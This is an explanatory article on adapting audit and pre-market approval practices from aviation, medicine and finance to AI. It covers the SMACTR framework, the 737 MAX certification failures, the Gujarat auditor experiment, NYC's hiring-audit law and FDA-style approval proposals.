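# Adapting audit and pre-market approval from finance, medicine and aviation to AI

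## The 2020 framework: internal audits modelled on aviation, medicine and finance

An audit checks a product, process or company against stated expectations, standards or claims. Under pre-market approval, a product may not go on sale until a regulator accepts the developer's evidence that it is safe and works. Finance, medicine and aviation have used one or both for decades, and since 2020 researchers have proposed copying parts of these regimes for artificial intelligence (AI).

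Audits differ by who carries them out. In a first-party, or internal, audit, the company checks itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or other contractual counterparty does the checking or hires someone to do it. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body does the checking, and this body may be a regulator. The AI Now Institute, a research group, uses these categories to distinguish the auditors' different incentives. The company or product under audit is called the auditee.

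In finance, auditors check whether a company's accounts are accurate and whether its internal controls work. Makers of medical devices must show that a product suits its stated purpose and that they have reduced the foreseeable risks. For riskier products, the US Food and Drug Administration reviews the evidence before sale. In aviation, the regulator approves an aircraft's design and then the factory. Each finished aircraft also needs its own certificate.

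By 2020, most AI audits were done by outside academics and journalists, who tested systems already on the market, after the harm had been done. One such audit found large gaps in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men in commercial facial-analysis systems. Outsiders could usually see only a model's outputs, because companies treat training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed moving the audit inside the company and before the launch. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google. The auditors it proposes are employees who check a product against the company's published principles while engineers are still building it, and who can recommend dropping it. The paper praises this work as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

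### What the framework borrows

Raji and colleagues took three tools from aerospace, including the design checklist and traceability. The checklist, the simplest of the three, would contain open questions ("describe how you assessed this risk") because engineers tick yes/no boxes without thinking. Traceability means keeping a record that links each requirement to its source and to the part of the design that meets it. This is harder in AI than in avionics because developers often cannot say where a large dataset came from or what a model's internal numbers mean.

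The third tool is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists how a design could fail and ranks the failures by likelihood and severity. The team first collects known problems from the literature, technical documents and interviews with designers. It then works through the design looking for foreseeable failures and focuses on preventing the worst. Aerospace, chemical and medical-device engineers use FMEA. The authors knew of no earlier case of its use on the ethical risks of large AI products.

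The framework models its documentation on that of medical devices. US law requires device makers to follow "design controls", documented procedures which show that the finished product matches its intended use and that the makers anticipated the risks. The strictness of the controls depends on the intended use the maker declares. A tongue depressor is in the lowest risk class and a deep brain implant in the highest. Likewise, the same image-recognition algorithm could pose little risk when used to find cats but be dangerous when used to find tumours. Makers keep the evidence in a design history file, a record of every design input, review, test and change, together with a hazard analysis that they update as new risks appear.

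The framework's model for access comes from finance, where internal auditors can normally see any record and question anyone in the company. When accounting systems were automated in the 1950s, auditors kept doing manual checks "around the computer". Scandals in the 1970s and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, led auditors to examine the systems themselves. Outside auditors of AI see only outputs, so they are in roughly the same position as the auditors of the 1950s.

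The 2020 paper acknowledges that methods from these industries fit AI imperfectly. Aerospace and medical device firms write requirements first and test against them later, whereas AI teams work in fast cycles and often never write requirements down. A model also mixes its data sources, so a change to one input can alter its behaviour anywhere, and engineers cannot isolate and certify a single part.

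### Aviation: certification, delegation and the 737 MAX

Of the three industries, Raji and colleagues admire aviation most, and they cite its standard for critical systems, a probability of failure of no more than one in a billion per hour of use. Even this strict limit allows some failures. If failures are independent and occur at a rate λ per hour, the chance of at least one in T hours is 1 − e^(−λT). At one failure per billion hours, that chance is about 10% over 100 million hours of use (λT = 0.1) and 63% over a billion hours. An airliner also has many critical systems, each with its own small allowed probability of failure. Raji and colleagues use the Borel-Cantelli lemmas from probability theory to argue that safety work never ends, because failure becomes certain if the probabilities of independent failures add up without bound.

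A number of this kind protects only against failures that somebody has listed and classed as critical. Much of certification consists of making that list and agreeing how to test it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, divides the work into seven phases in the FAA's *How it Works* (2026):

1. The maker presents the project and applies, and the FAA makes an initial risk assessment.
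2. The FAA fixes the "certification basis", the set of rules this design must meet, with special conditions where needed.
3. The maker writes plans stating which test, analysis or simulation will show compliance with each rule, and the FAA evaluates them.
4. The FAA audits the factory and its quality system.
5. Prototypes go through inspection, ground tests and flight tests.
6. The FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design.
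7. The FAA issues a production certificate, which allows manufacture in series.

A new aircraft type takes five to nine years to certify, according to the FAA. A variant of an existing type can get an amended certificate, typically in three to five years. The Boeing 737 MAX received an amended certificate as the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967.

The FAA leaves most of the checks to manufacturers' own employees, whom it authorizes to find that a design complies under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, which dates from 2005. Boeing paid these "authorized representatives", but they acted for the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, explains that the manufacturer's staff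 were meant to handle familiar, low-risk items while the FAA kept whatever was new or critical to safety. But the FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification tasks to Boeing over time, from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before approval.

The inquiries that followed focused mainly on the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added this software because the MAX's engines, which were larger than its predecessor's and in a different position, made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, based on the reading of a single sensor. False readings triggered it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

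Some people at Boeing knew that MCAS could be dangerous. In a simulator in 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic"; federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew of the test result, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and pilot training. In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor, but Boeing still delivered the aircraft with the single-sensor design. Boeing never classed MCAS as critical to safety, a classification that would have drawn closer scrutiny from the FAA. The committee's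 staff concede that not every failure by the representatives to tell the FAA broke its rules. But in an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Staff at other manufacturers faced the same conflict. The Senate Commerce Committee heard from an employee who had to test GE engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing them to pass.

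Reviewers disagree about how much delegation itself was to blame. The House staff call it excessive. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, takes no position on delegation in general. According to AVweb's *Review Panel*, the same experts held that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA stays adequately involved. A special committee of outside experts was more favourable still. FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reports that the committee opposed any step that would "systematically dismantle" the system. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) took a middle position. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully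 understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the arrangement did not give Boeing's representatives enough independence.

The most troubling finding for anyone who wants to copy aviation's process is that everyone followed it. The rule for aircraft variants requires a new review only of the parts that a change affects. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA had applied this rule, and that it worked for separate changes but missed their combined effect on the whole aircraft and its crew. The reviewers wrote that compliance with every regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety".

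The FAA has continued to delegate despite all this. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* describes how Congress turned from streamlining certification to strengthening oversight during the 20 months when the MAX was out of service. In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations of an expert panel on the programme, 44 of which concerned Boeing alone. Walsh's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (2026) reports that in July 2026, after an eight-month review, the FAA gave Boeing back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for newly built 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. That power covers individual aircraft, not designs. The FAA approved the largest MAX variant that October. According to Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026),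 the approval triggered new safety requirements across the MAX fleet.

Raji and colleagues wrote before most of these findings appeared, and they cite the MAX accidents only as a reminder that safety work is never finished and that even one crash is a catastrophe. The later findings are more directly relevant to their proposal. Boeing's representatives had the same access that an internal auditor of AI would have to the engineers, the test results and the design while it could still change. Some of them spotted the fault, but nothing obliged the company to act on it.

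### The five stages of SMACTR

The framework is named SMACTR after its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Each stage must produce documents, called "artifacts".

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the product is for, whom it might harm and how similar products have fared | Ethical review of the use case; social impact assessment |
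| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them and begin the FMEA | Stakeholder map; overview of the system; interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development records and note what is missing | Design checklist; model cards; datasheets |
| Testing | Try to provoke the failures that the FMEA predicts | Results of adversarial tests; ethical risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and advise on launch | Final FMEA; mitigation plan; algorithmic design history file; summary report |

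A model card describes how developers built a model, what they intend it for and how well it performs for different groups of people. A datasheet gives similar information about a dataset, including who collected the data and how. The risk chart rates the risk of each failure as high, mid or low by combining its likelihood, which the auditors estimate from their tests, with its severity, which they take from the earlier stages. The algorithmic design history file follows the medical version and should let a later reader reconstruct the key decisions.

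Raji and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented consulting firm that has five AI principles, including privacy, safety and non-discrimination. A client wants a smile detector to trigger the camera in its photo booths. At the scoping stage this looks harmless, since the worst outcome is an annoyed or excluded customer. Mapping then shows that the detector will fail more often for people with autism, who may express emotion differently, and for people from cultures where it is not customary to smile in formal photographs.

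The auditors then collect the documents. The model card warns against reading a smile as a sign of happiness. The datasheet covers CelebA, a public set of about 200,000 face images, and shows that 77.8% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under. The paper also lists 85.8% of the faces as darker-skinned and 14.2% as lighter-skinned, but these two figures are swapped. Its source, *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), lists CelebA as 14.2% darker and 85.8% lighter. The audit later suggests adding more faces from under-represented groups, so a team that trusted the printed figures would add lighter-skinned faces and make the skew in skin colour worse.

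At the testing stage, the auditors test the detector on images chosen to confuse it. In the story, it performs worse for under-represented groups, which threatens the non-discrimination principle, and its use of face data threatens the privacy principle. At the reflection stage, these risks become conditions for launch. The engineers could retrain the model on more varied data and treat a smile as a pose rather than a sign of mood. The booth could display a privacy notice and leave the automatic trigger off until the customer agrees to it. Once the firm has met the conditions, it can approve the product.

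The same stages lead to a different result for the other client, which wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm may separate a family that could have recovered, and a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. The auditors test the model on varied profiles, looking for learned associations with race or social class. Technical measures can't settle which error is worse, so the firm has to state its values and choose. The authors think the project might stall, or that the firm might cancel it.

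Both clients are fictional, no model was run, and the paper reports no test error rates. It therefore demonstrates a procedure without measuring whether the procedure prevents harm. For evidence that it does, the paper relies on the record of internal quality audits in finance, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, all industries where regulators back the auditors.

### Limits and later use

Raji and colleagues acknowledge the framework's main weakness, which is that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit, and the exercise can decline into reputation management. They ask auditors to be mindful of their own biases and the company's, but this is weak protection against the problems the MAX inquiries describe. The framework lets auditors inform the decision to launch but gives them no power to block it.

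SMACTR also sets no pass mark. For example, if a classifier makes more mistakes with one group than with another, the framework doesn't specify how small the gap must be before launch. Safety engineers normally set a level below which they will tolerate a risk, such as aviation's one in a billion. "Closing the AI Accountability Gap" expresses hope that ethics can develop something similar but offers no figure, so a SMACTR audit can rank a product's risks without showing that any of them is low enough. The paper also leaves open which products a company should audit.

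To encourage use, Raji and colleagues published templates for the framework's documents and a worked file for the smile detector. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was then preparing a risk framework for AI, had a copy of the paper on its website by August 2021. This is a sign of interest from policymakers but little evidence of what companies did with the method, which is hard to establish from outside. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed the field in *Who Audits the Auditors?* and found AI audits still poorly defined. They warned that, without common standards, it is difficult to verify a claim that a product has passed an audit, whoever the auditor was.

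## The 2022 case for outside auditors and the evidence from other industries

An obvious remedy for an internal auditor's conflict of interest is to bring in an outside auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) examines how well this works in industries with long experience of it. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, the lead author of the 2020 framework, wrote the paper with Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho of Stanford University. They see value in internal audits but argue that nobody should rely on them alone.

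A company that audits itself tends to check what its customers and regulators care about. The maker of a policing tool will listen to police departments, but the people being policed may want something different. Internal auditors also tend to focus on problems they can easily measure. Critics faulted Twitter, Facebook and the hiring-software company HireVue for concentrating on statistical fairness and neglecting harder questions, such as whether a product worked at all.

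An internal auditor who finds something unwelcome may not be able to act on it. Raji and colleagues cite Google, which dismissed researchers on its AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, a technology that later became central to its plans. Timnit Gebru, one of the researchers who left, had co-written the 2020 framework. Facebook reportedly suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

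Official testers also miss problems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran regular tests of facial recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them after academics published the audit of facial-analysis systems described above. NIST found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

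### Five design features

Raji and colleagues surveyed audit schemes in fields from finance to nursing homes and children's toys, and compared them on five features.

| Feature | What it settles | Example from another industry |
|---|---|---|
| Target and scope | Which products to audit, and against what expectations | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of harm and flags products with repeated complaints for inspection |
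| Independence | Who chooses and pays the auditor, and for how long | US law requires the lead partner on a public company's financial audit to rotate |
| Access | What the auditor may see, and what protects the auditor from retaliation | Nursing-home inspectors can enter the premises |
| Professional standards | Who may audit, and by what methods | The FDA can withdraw a food auditor's accreditation if a supplier the auditor certified is later linked to an outbreak of illness |
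| Action after the audit | Who sees the results, and what must follow | The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety publishes crash-test results by make and model |

Every scheme in the survey where the auditee picks and pays the auditor had accreditation, meaning that an official or professional body recognizes an auditor as fit to do the work. Every scheme in the survey also gave auditors some access to confidential information, which outside auditors of AI have struggled to get.

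The paper's main warning is that an outside audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" if the auditee selects and pays the auditor, decides what the audit covers and what the auditor may see, and faces few consequences afterwards.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on independence comes from a two-year experiment on factory audits that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper, since auditors needed recertification every two years, could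 audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

But the plants chose and paid the auditors. Under this system a plant paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the measurements.

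The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Random selection put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
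3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

The researchers scored accuracy by subtracting the re-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and dividing by the standard deviation of the re-checks. They averaged these figures separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant the auditor matched the re-checks, and a negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

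Near the end of the second year, the researchers also re-checked plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

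The new system cut these false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mainly because they polluted water less. The fall came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. Plants at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost their utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% over the limit. The average fall also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group,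 and shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

The experiment is good evidence that incentives can change what auditors report, even when lying is already punishable. It is weaker evidence that outside audits would make AI safer. Gujarat had legal limits for each pollutant and standard ways to measure them, so a second team could test the same chimney and show that the first report was wrong. Many AI risks have no agreed limit, and developers may change the model between tests. Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a plant's electricity. Duflo and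 colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to other sectors, and that re-checkers might start to collude with auditors over a longer period.

### Accounting, supply chains and food inspection

The Enron scandal shows the risk of an auditor depending financially on its client. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from Enron, which overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Many observers think Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client contributed to the false accounts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies.

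Raji and colleagues cite two studies in the board's favour. One found that auditors subject to its inspections did better work than auditors it was not allowed to inspect, and the other found that inspections drove weaker auditors out of the market. They recommend a similar board for AI. But under the 2002 reform, the client still hires the auditor. Duflo and colleagues knew of no market where the audited party does not hire its auditor directly, so Gujarat's central fund is a much more radical change than anything in American accounting.

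Familiarity also threatens auditors' independence. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient towards factories they had inspected before. The evidence on whether rotating auditors helps is mixed. One study of financial audits found few benefits from changing the lead partner, although companies corrected their past accounts more often in the two years after a change. A new auditor also has to learn the business, which could take a long time at a large AI company. Just understanding the data behind its housing advertisements might be a substantial job.

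Raji and colleagues find good evidence for professional training but little for licensing. Food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code, and a randomized trial showed that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Several studies found that stricter licensing of accountants had no meaningful effect on quality. A study of stricter licensing for dentists found no improvement in patients' results, and studies of teachers had mixed results. Licensing also tends to reduce the supply of workers. Raji and colleagues therefore prefer accreditation by a professional body, with some public oversight.

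The evidence favours unannounced inspections. Patients at 205 English hospitals found the wards cleaner during periods when inspections took place, which suggests that hospitals prepare for inspectors. In nursing homes, unannounced visits gave better information about the quality of care. An analysis of PricewaterhouseCoopers' factory monitoring found that the accounting firm's audits missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. An AI developer could similarly screen what an auditor sees by choosing the model version and the documents.

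Complaints can help regulators decide where to inspect. Complaints about nursing homes, for example, predicted how the homes would perform at their next inspection. But people in poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about street conditions, so a regulator that waits for complaints may overlook those neighbourhoods. Publishing inspection results has a mixed record. One study found that it made food businesses more compliant, while another found inflated restaurant grades and a grading scheme that drew inspectors away from more serious hazards.

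In most of these studies, inspectors broadly know what a violation looks like. The studies help predict how auditors will behave under pressure, but they can't provide the tests that AI auditing still lacks.

### HireVue and New York's hiring law

HireVue, which sells software that assesses job candidates, commissioned an audit from an outside consulting firm, ORCAA. The audit covered documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and included no independent evaluation of its data or models. HireVue controlled the scope and handled public communication of the results, and anyone who wanted to read them had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. So HireVue kept control of nearly everything that Raji and colleagues consider important.

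Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly "bias audit" from an independent auditor, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination under a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

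In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find employers' audits and notices. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The sample came mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

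These low numbers do not prove that employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. An employer with no public report might not use such a tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might have commissioned an audit and kept it private. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this inability to tell a law-abiding employer from a violator.

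The published results also probably make the tools on the market look better than they are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports fell below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools violate the rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer who publishes a bad result gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, and such a suit could cost far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day.

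A larger search had similar results. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for reports. By November 2024 they had found 44, covering 116 bias audits. They located audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many reports lacked demographic data for some applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues calculated that tools that seemed to pass the four-fifths rule could often fail it once they accounted for the missing data.

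The city did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

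The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints and stronger reviews of bias audits, but declined to investigate the potential violations fully, to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a way to find violators without waiting for complaints. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department cited limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The 32 companies had all published audits, so their record is weak evidence about employers that had published none.

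Local Law 144 is a poor test of how well outside auditing can work. Employers choose the auditor and largely decide whether the law applies to them, while the software's maker usually holds the data and code that the auditor would need. The city keeps no central register of results. Still, the law shows that requiring employers to hire an outside auditor achieves little when the other design features are missing.

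### Audits of frontier AI companies

Later proposals extend outside audits from individual products to whole companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) focuses on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Auditors would check a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would also examine how the company makes safety decisions and how it uses models internally, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has access to it.

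The proposal grades audits by AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence a reader can place in the findings:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less trust in the company's statements, and looks at risks across the company. The authors want the leading developers to reach it soon.
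- AAL-3 and AAL-4 demand still more verification and are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

Such a grade would have made the HireVue audit harder to oversell, since readers could have seen how little the auditor had checked. Findings would also expire when the conditions behind them changed, because a model update can make an audit misleading within days or weeks.

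Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea of an "auditor of auditors" from finance, using the PCAOB as a model. This non-profit body would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people moving between AI companies and audit firms would face a waiting period. The paper also calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the auditee pay, the feature changed most sharply in Gujarat, but does not commit to one in its main recommendations.

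Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing, partly because governments may lack the expertise and speed. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which drew on audit regimes in nine industries, proposed a larger role for public bodies. It recommended that they take a direct part in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's inner workings, because the risks are high, the information is sensitive and companies' claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors under public supervision could check governance and security, and run tests that need only a model's outputs. Under this plan, a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of public staff. Both proposals call for supervision of private auditors, and they differ mainly on whether the state should also do the most sensitive testing itself.

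### Secrecy, cost and the supply of auditors

Companies often say that outside audits would expose their trade secrets. Raji and colleagues reply that other industries have the same problem and still let auditors in. In NIST's facial recognition tests, companies run their models through a special interface, so NIST can test them without obtaining the code. The FDA publishes only a summary of the evidence on a medical device, with confidential material removed. The PCAOB keeps some defects it finds in audit firms private if the firms fix them within 12 months. For AI, Raji and colleagues suggest a register of audit results, with summaries open to the public or to approved applicants.

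Access through an interface limits auditors to a model's outputs. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to see model internals, training processes and governance records as well. The most sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where a few members of the audit team would read it under a strict non-disclosure agreement. This agreement would cover the raw material, and the auditor would publish the conclusions. HireVue's agreement, by contrast, bound people who wanted to read the results.

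The expense of audits is a fair objection, especially for small companies. One study put the average cost of complying with Sarbanes-Oxley's financial reporting rules at $2.2 million per public company. Raji and colleagues suggest keeping audits narrow. An auditor could spend almost unlimited time investigating whether an advertising platform is biased, but checking whether it breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act is more manageable. Regulators could also concentrate on products that attract repeated complaints, though New York's hotline shows how easily that approach can fail.

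Qualified auditors are also scarce. A 2022 bill in Congress would have given the Federal Trade Commission 75 new staff to help fill the gap. Raji and colleagues would also accredit journalists, law firms and public interest groups, and they object to the EU's Digital Services Act for reserving outside access to academics. Accreditation could bring legal protection, which outside auditors currently lack. Facebook, for example, sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying its advertisements. Auditors who sold a company's secrets or mishandled its data would lose their credentials. Brundage and colleagues propose similar legal protection, and would let small audit firms form consortia when none has all the necessary skills. They want the profession to grow quickly without losing quality, which will be difficult if AI auditors initially disagree as often as the food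 inspectors did.

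## The 2023 proposal to require approval before sale

A product can go on sale even after an auditor finds a serious fault in it. Under pre-market approval, a regulator decides whether the product can be sold. The FDA has this power over new drugs and the riskiest medical devices, and people who want a similar rule for AI often cite it as their model.

Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) set out an early version of the idea. Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice, proposed a federal agency that would approve complex and dangerous algorithms before sale and leave most software alone. His sample standard for self-driving cars would require the developer to show, with 95% confidence, that its car has fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on 2012 traffic data. Tutt does not calculate how much driving this would take, but it comes to about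 265 million miles without a fatal accident. The agency could also approve an algorithm with conditions, such as limiting cruise control to highways.

Tutt wanted a single agency because the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aircraft, and two regulators could judge it differently. He used the FDA's history to answer those who thought it too early for a regulator. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous antifreeze chemical without testing it for toxicity. More than 100 people died, most of them children, and in 1938 Congress authorized review before sale. Congress tightened the rules for clinical trials after thalidomide, a sedative that the FDA had held back, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children worldwide. Tutt hoped to set up the agency for algorithms before a comparable disaster. This history explains how Americans came to accept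 pre-market approval, but it can't show that software is enough like a drug for the same process to work.

On 16 May 2023, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marcus asked for "a safety review like we use with the FDA" before companies release AI systems widely. According to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing* (2023), he also wanted an agency that could recall flawed systems. In his *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), Marcus added that the companies should pay for inspections. Others made similar calls that year, but few explained how a process for drugs and devices would work for a general-purpose AI model.

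### The study and its method

*Safe before sale* (2023), published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, tried to supply the missing detail. Its authors are Merlin Stein, a doctoral student at Oxford, and Connor Dunlop, who worked on EU policy at the institute. They asked when FDA-style approval reduces risk and how regulators might apply it to foundation models, which are AI models that can do many tasks and serve as the base for other products.

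Stein and Dunlop reviewed the literature and held 20 interviews: nine with civil society organizations, six with experts on medical software regulation, three with leading AI labs and two with outside evaluators and auditors of AI. The medical experts included former FDA leaders. Such interviews can establish how the FDA's process works and which parts of it insiders value, but not how many injuries it prevents, which would take a comparison with similar products that skipped it. Stein and Dunlop acknowledge that their sample was small and that many interviewees may strongly favour the FDA's approach. They did not try to decide whether it is the best approach for AI.

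### How the FDA approves a device

The FDA puts low-risk devices in Class I, medium-risk devices in Class II and devices that could cause severe harm in Class III. Stein and Dunlop describe the process for new types of Class III software, with some steps borrowed from the process for drugs.

| Step | What the developer must do | What the FDA does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discovery and development | Work out the risk class, run internal tests, and record the data and algorithms | Advises on the risk class and the research to come |
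| 2. Pre-clinical research | Show basic safety, for example through animal tests | Reviews the results and decides whether human trials may start |
| 3. Clinical research | Obtain ethical approval and test the product on people | Approves the design of the trial beforehand |
| 4. FDA review | Submit evidence that the product is safe and works, and give access to records and facilities | Approves the product or asks for more evidence |
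| 5. Post-market monitoring | Report harm and document any changes | Reviews safety data, inspects the company and can issue a recall |

The process has several approval gates, where a product needs the regulator's consent to proceed. Before starting human trials, a developer must show that the product is safe enough to test on volunteers. Before selling it, the developer must also show that it works. The developer and the FDA agree on a trial's "endpoints", the outcomes that will count as success, before the trial begins, so that the company can't choose a flattering measure after seeing the results.

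Stein and Dunlop credit five features of this system with reducing risk:

- Riskier and more novel products face more scrutiny.
- FDA staff deal directly with developers from an early stage.
- The agency can demand trial results, patient data and in some cases internal emails.
- Developers carry the burden of proof, so they have a reason to teach the FDA about their technology.
- The FDA balances safety against access to new treatments, which helps it keep political support for its powers.

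The authors believe the five features together keep drugs and devices safe in most cases. They base this on interviews and history, and cannot say how much each contributes.

### A worked example

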